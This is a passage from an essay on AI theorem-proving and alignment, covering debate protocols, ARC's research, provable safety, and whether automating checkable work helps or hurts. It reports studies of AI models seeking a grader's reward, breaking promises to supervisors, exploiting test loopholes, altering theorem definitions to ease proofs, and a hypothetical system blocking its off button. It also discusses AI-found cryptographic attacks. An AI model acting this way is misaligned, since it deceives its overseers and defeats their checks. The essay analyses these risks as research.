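*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the source of the experiment in the table, tests methods that train a model to be more consistent. It includes a mathematical proposition that when a method selects answers by a score, its effect on misbehaviour should depend on how closely the score tracks misbehaviour. In most of the experiments the score hardly tracked misbehaviour, yet the training still changed how the models behaved. Two of the methods reduced misbehaviour by 22% and 17% even when they selected nothing. The proposition was correct, and Lean could have confirmed that, but checking it in Lean would not have revealed that the mechanism it described was mostly not at work.

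Paul Christiano, one of the two men who bet on the olympiad, made the conceptual claim in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. A commenter objected that today's models already fail to do what people intend, so it made no sense to ask whether the methods would keep working. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. The disagreement was therefore partly about what "break down" meant, and no experiment can settle the rest today because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

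*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what to measure. Researchers cannot safely give a very capable AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes such as honesty. Even a well-run experiment therefore depends on a conceptual judgement that the substitute is a good one.

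A single line of research can also combine these kinds. Carlsmith lists the original 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual work, although it included a theorem. Since then, some researchers have proved theorems under more realistic assumptions, and others have tested debate on language models.

### Debate as a mathematical problem

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for the judge. Each debater can attack one step of the opponent's argument, then one part of that step, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

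Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. The first theorems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Debaters with realistic computing limits face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a liar splits an easy question into very hard subquestions, so that the opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem for stable arguments, whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims.

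*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice, the first debater, splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob, the second debater, shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on a few of them, she loses. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and they debate it in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, d, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

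Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking one she lied about. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may have lied about just one, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%.

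The protocol measures this fragility with the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false subclaims would change it, so they have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in every round, so Alice loses a debate of d rounds with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. The table assumes three rounds with 99 subclaims in each:

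| Alice's argument at each step | Limit on ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Checking every final subclaim would take 970,299 judgements. The first kind of argument avoids a very large number of these, but the third avoids none. Mathematical proofs are mostly of the third kind, because one false step invalidates a proof. The protocol suits claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

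Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that can only ask the judge questions does much better. When ρ is 4 at each of three steps, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements. A method that needs far fewer would have to use some knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict. One precise version of this problem is to assume that the judge's answers follow an unknown formula with at most s logical steps, and ask whether fewer than about ρᵈ questions are then enough.

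The paper mentions no AI help with its proofs. But in October OpenAI's model settled much older questions in complexity theory, including the Unique Games Conjecture, so AI could probably solve a debate problem stated this exactly. Readability could be a bigger obstacle. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that conjecture for years, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. People who want to use a safety theorem have to understand its assumptions, even if they never read its proof.

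### What the debate theorem needs from the world

The theorem treats the human judge as an oracle whose answer to a final question is correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose the judge errs at random on 1% of questions. An honest Alice would then win all 191 debates only about 15% of the time, so if a single loss were enough to convict her, she would usually be convicted despite being honest. Counting losses works better, because an honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a liar at least 2.5%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 800 debates, if the errors are independent and their rate is known.

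More debates don't help if the judge gets the same questions wrong every time. In the first row of the table, Alice needs 17 false subclaims at the first step, then 17 beneath each false subclaim at each of the next two steps. The judge therefore has to accept 17³ = 4,913 false answers, or about 0.5% of all the possible final questions. A judge who is right about 99.5% of the time could be fooled in every debate if Alice can choose false subclaims that lead to the questions the judge gets wrong. The limit on ρ offers some protection, because if all 99 subclaims had to be true, Alice would need only one question that the judge always gets wrong.

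The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and answer all of its subquestions correctly. Otherwise she can lose even though her claim is true. Bob must follow the protocol, which is fairly easy because he only has to understand the argument's structure and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

Training might also fail to produce an honest Alice. Honesty is her best strategy whatever Bob does. This improves on the earlier protocol, whose guarantee held only on average over many questions. But a lying Alice may still win 63 out of 64 debates, so training would have to detect a difference of less than two percentage points in the win rate, while the judge's errors create noise of a similar size. Even if training succeeds, the result covers only answers given under the rules of the debate. It doesn't imply that the same model will be honest when it writes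 code overnight with no opponent or judge.

### Predicting rare failures without waiting for them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now runs again, studies model failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find reliably. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it about 99.9% of the time. ARC wants to estimate how often such failures happen by analysing the model's internal calculations instead of waiting for them to appear in tests.

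Its method relies on heuristic arguments, reasoned estimates that can change when somebody supplies more information. ARC's *Research update* gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digit of the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90, because digits average 4.5. The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth decimal digit is 5, and the estimate rises to 90.5. The first guess was sensible, although unlike a proof it could be wrong.

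The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to show that an estimate based on a neural network's weights can always be at least as good as one based on testing random inputs, for the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls its first formal statement of this principle imperfect. There has been progress on simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that is more efficient than sampling for a basic type of neural network with random weights, both in theory and in experiments. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates.

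A prover could work on a cleaner problem from the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

A random circuit almost never has this property. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each one has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. With n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the chance that there are none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. If a circuit has property P anyway, there should be a reason. The conjecture is that some fast checking program V exists such that:

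- for every circuit with property P, there is a reasonably short explanation that V accepts;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

V doesn't have to be right about every circuit, so its explanations can be weaker than proofs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

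An outright disproof of the conjecture would be a major result, because it would also prove that P and NP are different. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide directly whether a circuit has the property, and the conjecture would be true. A more realistic target is a proof, or a disproof that assumes some standard belief from cryptography.

Nobody seems to have announced a solution, whether by people or by AI, but AI has become part of the work. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical research, and ARC is hiring someone to speed up that automation. He gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

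A proof of the conjecture would still provide little information about a trained model. It would show that short explanations exist, but ARC needs a practical way to find them for networks with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the workings of a finished network could be obscured in a way that no fast analysis can undo. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training, while their structure is still forming.

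### Theories of learning and agents

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy studies what an ideal agent would learn and do, and what it could be guaranteed to achieve. An agent much smaller than its world can't have a hypothesis that describes that world exactly, though standard theories often assume it does. In Kosoy's approach, a hypothesis can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the agent tries to do well in the worst case within that range.

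An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a probability that can vary between 40% and 70% from one play to the next, and the second pays $1 with a probability between 50% and 55%. Only the second guarantees an average of at least 50 cents, but the agent doesn't know these ranges at the start. Its regret after T plays is 0.5T minus its total winnings in dollars. If the first machine pays out 70% of the time for a while, the agent can play it without regret, but it has to notice when the payouts become less frequent.

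A prover could take a family of such hypotheses and look for a learning rule whose average regret per play shrinks to zero for every member. It would then have to prove how fast the regret shrinks and whether any rule could be faster. Kosoy has proved bounds of this kind for some families. There is no prominent report of an AI result on this agenda in 2026, though such bounds look well suited to AI because they have exact statements and established proof techniques. Nobody has shown that today's neural networks learn by anything like these rules, so the bounds may not apply to them.

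*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies learning theory more directly to training. It treats an intended goal as a large family of imperfect tests, each with its own examples and passing mark. It then examines how many of these tests a model has to see in training to do well on the rest. The guarantee depends on how well the family of tests represents what people want.

Other work tries to infer what an agent believes from what it does. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a medical example to explain a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one can work. Suppose the first cures 90% of patients who have the condition, and the second cures 60% of those who don't. An ideal agent should switch to the first when the condition's probability rises above 40%, because at that point the two treatments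 are equally likely to work (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6). An observer who sees the agent switch at 40% can infer that it believes the first treatment's cure rate among patients it can help is 1.5 times the second's.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal and can query its exact choices without limit. Levine asks for a version that works from a limited number of observed actions. That problem is also precise enough for a prover. Solving it would not reveal an unknown goal, since the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs.

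### Proving that a system is safe

The most direct proposal is to require a proof of safety before an AI system acts. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes this even for AI systems that nobody understands, because people can check a proof without trusting its author, as they do with Lean certificates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) develops this into a three-part framework: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

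A typical problem for a prover is to find a safe set of states. Call the system's current state s and its controller π, and let w be any outside disturbance that the model allows. The model gives the next state as f(s, π(s), w). The prover has to find a set S that contains every starting state and no dangerous one, and show that f(s, π(s), w) is also in S for every s in S and every allowed w. The system then starts in S and can never leave it.

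For a warehouse robot, S might contain every state in which the robot can still stop before it hits an obstacle. A robot moving at v metres per second and braking at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 2 metres per second with b = 2, that is 1 metre, so the robot can stop before an obstacle 1.5 metres away. But if the floor is wet and b falls to 1, the robot needs 2 metres and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the braking of a dry floor, so it doesn't apply here.

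Engineers can measure floors and brakes, but it is much harder to model how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice, or to define mathematically which reactions count as harm. So far, this difficulty has limited the approach mostly to narrow systems, such as controllers and security software.

AI has clearly made proofs easier to produce. A supporter of formal verification, commenting on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The experts were right about the theorems, but the applications have been slower to appear, and nobody has announced a proof that a leading language model is safe in general use. ARIA, a British government research agency, is now paying for tools that let many AI agents produce formally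 verified work. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* includes the research question of how to express safety requirements for more kinds of systems.

### Are definitions the hard part?

Critics of the mathematical approach mostly accept that AI can prove theorems, but they doubt that anyone knows which theorems to ask for. A commenter on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* who had worked on security proofs in cryptography feared that a design would be proved safe under a faulty definition of "safe". Cryptographers still make this kind of mistake after decades of practice, even though "secure" is a much narrower idea than "safe".

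Another commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* calls many of the key alignment problems either ill-defined or too hard. One example is how an agent should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists to study, so someone must first decide what properties a good answer should have, which takes philosophical progress.

One ARC researcher's personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, supports the critics on some points. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", a central word in its programme. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives good-looking answers for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a well-defined conjecture, so an AI prover can't help with it yet.

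Levine's survey contains a good example of how much a definition can contribute. Two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The obvious safe rule is to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself, but then even a different variable name prevents cooperation. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem likely to wait forever. The difficult part was thinking of FairBot, since the proof that they cooperate is a simple application of a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb.

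The reply to the critics is that people rarely find the right definition on the first attempt, and quick proofs let them try many more, improving the definition after each failure. Suppose a researcher calls an AI system controllable if it shuts down whenever somebody presses its off button. A system that locks everyone out of the room meets that definition, because nobody can press the button. Given a simple model with a button, a door and a few possible actions, an AI prover could probably find this loophole in minutes. The researcher might then forbid the system to block the button, and the prover might find a system that talks people out of pressing it.

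Debate research has already gone through one such correction without AI. The main theorem in the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper was wrong because they had defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on what is known about other subclaims, instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, joined the paper as authors, and later helped write the stronger protocol of October 2026. A serious attempt to prove the original theorem in Lean would have run into the same error, and with today's AI systems that attempt might take days.

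Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, describes a plan to write safety conjectures in Lean and then use a lot of AI computing to try to settle them. Its author had already seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. This is the statement fidelity problem again, and it is worse here than for the Riemann hypothesis because there is no agreed definition to compare the Lean version with.

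AI systems can also propose the problems. Levine says that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey, which he has since put online for mathematicians to correct and extend. Nobody has yet reported how many of these problems are useful, but if most turn out to be, the critics' position will look much weaker.

The reply is strongest where people can easily recognise a bad result, as with the locked door. A prover can then discard hundreds of poor definitions, leaving researchers to work on the few that survive. The reply is much weaker where people disagree about the result. ARC's plan eventually needs a mathematical function that scores how good a model's actions are, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. A prover could work out what any proposed function implies, but people would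 still have to agree on whether they wanted that function.

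## If checkable work is automated first, does that help or hurt alignment?

AI systems can now prove theorems that alignment researchers could use. Getting strong provers early could help alignment, because researchers would have them before AI is strong at everything else. It could also hurt, because AI companies can automate their own measurable research and build more capable systems sooner.

### The argument that it helps

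The hopeful argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become excellent at proofs while they are still too weak in other ways to be dangerous.
2. People can rely on the proofs without trusting the system that wrote them.
3. Researchers can state important safety problems precisely enough for a prover to work on them.
4. Somebody spends enough on those problems before much stronger AI arrives.
5. The solutions make the stronger AI safer.

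The independent checks of the Riemann proof are strong evidence for premise 2, that people can trust a proof without trusting its author, as long as they check the formal statement.

The evidence for Premise 1, that provers arrive before dangerous AI, is mixed. The models that settle famous conjectures still don't meet Epoch AI's standard on ordinary office work. But a system can be dangerous without being good at everything, and in 2026 unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

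Premise 3, that researchers can state the problems precisely, holds best for software. For example, a developer might want a proof that an AI agent's sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, sends data out only through a channel that people monitor, which is an exact claim about a program. Alignment theory fits the premise less well because its results, such as the theorems on AI debate, depend on how human judges and trained models actually behave.

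Premise 4, that somebody pays for the work, looks weak so far. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and nobody has reported a similar effort on an alignment conjecture. This could change within weeks if a company decided to fund one. Premise 5 has no direct evidence yet, because nobody has announced an AI-proved theorem that made a leading model safer.

### The argument that it hurts

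The pessimistic argument also has five premises:

1. Much of the research that makes AI more capable has a score, such as how well a model predicts text.
2. AI automates research with a score before research without one.
3. Capability research therefore speeds up more than safety research.
4. Some of the most important safety work is conceptual and has no score.
5. Developers don't wait for that work to catch up.

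Premises 1 and 2, about research with scores, have fairly good support. TasteVal, for example, found Claude Opus 5.5 more efficient than human experts at choosing AI experiments when it could see its scores. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They warn that this number measures activity rather than useful research, and that people still steer the work.

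The evidence for premise 3, that capability research pulls ahead, is therefore incomplete, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a new model takes 18 months of measurable work. Showing that it is safe takes six months of measurable work and 12 months of conceptual work. AI then makes measurable work ten times faster and conceptual work twice as fast:

| | Without AI | With AI |
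|---|---|---|
| Build the model | 18 months | 1.8 months |
| Show that it is safe | 18 months | 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 months |

Safety work becomes almost three times faster, but it now finishes nearly five months after the model instead of at the same time. The gap is smaller if capability research also needs new concepts. For example, if three of the 18 months of model building were conceptual work, the model would take three months to build and the gap would be 3.6 months.

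Joe Carlsmith's view that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science weakens premise 4, since AI could speed up those experiments too. The problem persists, though, because the remaining conceptual work would still determine when the safety research finishes. Premise 5, that developers don't wait, is a prediction about what companies and governments will choose to do.

The two arguments are compatible, because AI could greatly increase the total amount of safety research and still leave less of it finished by the time a dangerous system exists. The amount finished by then matters more, so faster safety research is not enough to show that automating checkable work first helps alignment.

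### Is judging research easier than producing it?

AI could also do the conceptual work if people could tell good work from bad. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, has argued for this plan for years. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) described OpenAI's approach as training models on human feedback, using AI to help people evaluate answers, and automating alignment research.

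In 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level and have it solve the rest of the problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives a deadline of four years, which would be mid-2027. Carlsmith explains that the idea is attractive because making superintelligence safe may require a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

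The plan depends on people being able to judge work that they couldn't have produced. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that judging academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. Other areas have exceptions, some of which came up in the same talk. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

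Leike's claim that checking work is easier than producing it is clearly right for formal proofs. The checker con-leche took about three minutes to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people had failed to find for 167 years. The claim is much less certain for conceptual arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet.

John Wentworth and other alignment researchers object that judging fails where experts can't recognise good work. A related comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that an AI system searching for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. It concludes that when this is the main problem, judging proposals isn't easier than producing them.

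Whether the objection succeeds depends on the kind of mistakes reviewers make. Suppose a reviewer scores each proposal at its true quality plus an error, where both follow bell curves with the same spread, and picks the proposal with the highest score. The table shows the chosen proposal's true quality in standard deviations above average. In the last column, one proposal in 200 also has a convincing flaw that raises its score by six of those standard deviations.

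| Proposals to choose from | Ordinary mistakes only | With rare, very convincing flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Choosing from more proposals gives a better result when the mistakes are ordinary, even though half of the winner's high score is due to error. But when some proposals have convincing flaws, choosing from 1,000 gives a worse result than choosing from ten, because a large search is almost certain to include a few of them, and one usually wins.

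As a partial remedy, Leike's plan has other AI systems criticise each proposal. A flaw that a reviewer would miss can be obvious once somebody points it out. This works if the critics find flaws that the reviewer misses, but fails if both find the same bad arguments convincing.

Reviewers can reject many good proposals without losing much, because AI can easily write more, but they must avoid accepting a bad one on an important question. Leike's claim is probably true of most experimental work, where a reviewer can ask for another experiment. It is doubtful for the conceptual questions that worry Wentworth, which are the ones people would most like help with.

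### A model that works for its grader

Convincing flaws will be more common if training teaches AI systems to seek a reviewer's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

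Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. They used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

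They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

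The design depends on the conflict with users because a well-meaning model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

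On average across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more as its training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
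|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. It could keep its promises, and usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a simpler example. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

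These results don't describe OpenAI's released o3, because the tested versions had no safety training. They also come mainly from a single training run. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable tasks. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but nobody has shown that. So far, the evidence supports the claim that this kind of training can make a model reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

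### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose an AI system writes 100 research proposals, of which 30 overstate their evidence. A grader accepts 12 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70. If training continues until the system writes only proposals like the 26 accepted ones, 46% of its proposals will overstate their evidence, up from 30%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If s stays fixed for each answer, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s. The trait becomes more common if training favours answers that happen to have it, and less common if training disfavours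 them.

The researchers tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured how strongly wrong hints influenced the model, and the equation closely tracked how this influence changed during training. The experiment was small, with 100 training steps per run and three runs per condition, but its checker was exact. Training with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can therefore still change traits that the checker doesn't measure.

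On 3 December, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of bad traits. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

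*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy mathematical model. In that model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, it becomes dominant when training is varied enough. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every test, rather than on just one kind, as a narrower trick would.

A model's reward-seeking does little damage to a mathematician who checks its proofs in Lean. A model that optimizes only for passing the checker still has to produce a valid proof, and the main way to cheat is to exploit a badly written theorem statement. In conceptual research, a person or another AI system grades the work, so the model can also pass with an argument that is convincing but wrong. The same model could be a reliable prover and an unreliable alignment researcher, and its record in mathematics would not show that its alignment research was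 unreliable.

Training on checkable work could strengthen reward-seeking, a risk that neither list of premises includes. The harm would come when people gave the model work that nobody can check. The o3 results are consistent with this, because the run was capability training with no safety training. Nobody has yet tested whether training on proofs alone makes a model worse at conceptual research.

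Reward-seeking would also make safety tests less informative. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment tests because it has worked out what they reward. Training it to stop misbehaving may only teach it what graders currently reward, without changing what it pursues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already warned in February that models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests.

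### Mathematical skill and the security of the internet

AI that is strong at mathematics can weaken security by finding better attacks on cryptographic algorithms. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two such algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

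The findings announced in December were more serious. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the algorithms that keep internet traffic secure. Because these flaws are mathematical, a program that used the affected algorithms would be insecure even if it had been formally verified to follow its specification.

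The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as strong evidence that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. That reading is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it while the methods stay secret.

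In cryptography, checkability favours the attacker. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler improvements are harder to check, even with Lean. Defenders have no quick test to show that an algorithm is secure, so they trust it because many people have tried and failed to break it.

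The same asymmetry exists in alignment. A tester needs only one example to show that a model misbehaves, but can't show that it never will, however many tests they run. AI that is good at checkable work should therefore help people find failures sooner than it helps them prove that there are none.

These discoveries affected security before anyone could identify an AI-proved theorem that made a leading model safer. This counts against the assumption that an AI system that is good only at mathematics is harmless. However, the companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models and told the government, which gave defenders time to act. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

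They can move this quickly because cryptographers had already prepared a replacement. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to switch to if current training methods fail. The attack on HAWK also shows that a scheme isn't safe from AI just because it was designed to resist quantum computers.

### Should early success in mathematics shorten other forecasts?

Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two men who bet on the olympiad, calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the opposite view, that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

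Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a forecaster should update. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance to the broad view, on which an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis will soon match people at most intellectual work. They also thought a proof in 2026 was three times as likely on the broad view as on the narrow one. The proof should then raise the 30% to about 56%.

The same forecaster should also account for the fact that no model met Epoch AI's standard for everyday work in November. If that result is half as likely on the broad view as on the narrow one, the 56% falls to about 39%. The forecaster should still expect general AI sooner than before, but by much less than the proof alone would suggest. Other people will choose different numbers, and anyone who once treated the Riemann hypothesis as the last thing AI would do must either shorten their forecast a lot or admit they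 misunderstood what the proof required.

Forecasts for mathematics based on slow past progress were wrong by years. That is a reason to trust similar forecasts for other fields less, and to shorten them, at least where the work has clear scores.

AI could also speed up AI research. Williams thinks solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. A feedback loop would follow if better AI sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Li and colleagues say that the mathematical results and the growing use of coding agents make this idea more concrete but don't show that such a loop exists. A new mathematical result is only a candidate idea until people have checked it and used it.

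Forecasters should therefore move their dates most for measurable work, including much of AI engineering, and less for work that depends on judgement. A single date for "general AI" hides this difference. Both alignment arguments are about the period after measurable work is automated but before work that depends on judgement is.

### Pacing development and choosing what to formalise

If capability research speeds up more than conceptual safety work, spending more on safety may not be enough. Li and colleagues model a race between capability and oversight in which oversight gets a fixed share of the effort. In their model, whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on how strongly each side benefits as AI improves. The size of oversight's share affects that outcome only in one borderline case.

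For example, suppose capability grows fourfold each year while oversight only doubles. The strength of oversight relative to capability then halves every year, whether oversight gets 10% of the effort or 50%. If output is proportional to effort, the larger share delays the decline to any given level by about 2.3 years. That time could be very valuable, but people would have to use it to make oversight improve faster or to slow capability research.

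A pause of fixed length could be too short or needlessly long, so it would be better to make the next step depend on the slowest piece of necessary safety work. In the earlier calculation, a developer would have the model after 1.8 months but wait until month 6.6 to use it. Li and colleagues also find that, in their mathematical model, any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research keeps growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth is still extremely fast with the delay, and they don't present the model as a forecast of real AI development.

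The main objection is that others won't wait. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument against one company pausing its defensive research alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that covers the leading developers and lets defensive work continue. The two companies are rivals, yet they have already coordinated with the US government on disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses.

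Meanwhile, researchers can prepare problems for provers. The best candidates have definitions that people can judge easily and assumptions that somebody can measure, and their solutions wouldn't do much to make AI more capable. These four would be sensible places to start:

| Problem | Why it suits a prover now | What a proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's sandbox sends data out only through a monitored channel | It is an exact claim about existing code | Faulty hardware, and people whom the agent persuades to help it |
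| New post-quantum software follows the published standard | Companies are installing this software now | Whether somebody can break the mathematics behind the standard |
| An AI debate gives the right verdict despite a certain rate of judging errors | It extends existing theorems | How often real judges err, and on which questions |
| A grader's errors make a bad trait spread only if they exceed some limit | The Price equation is a starting point | Which traits to measure |

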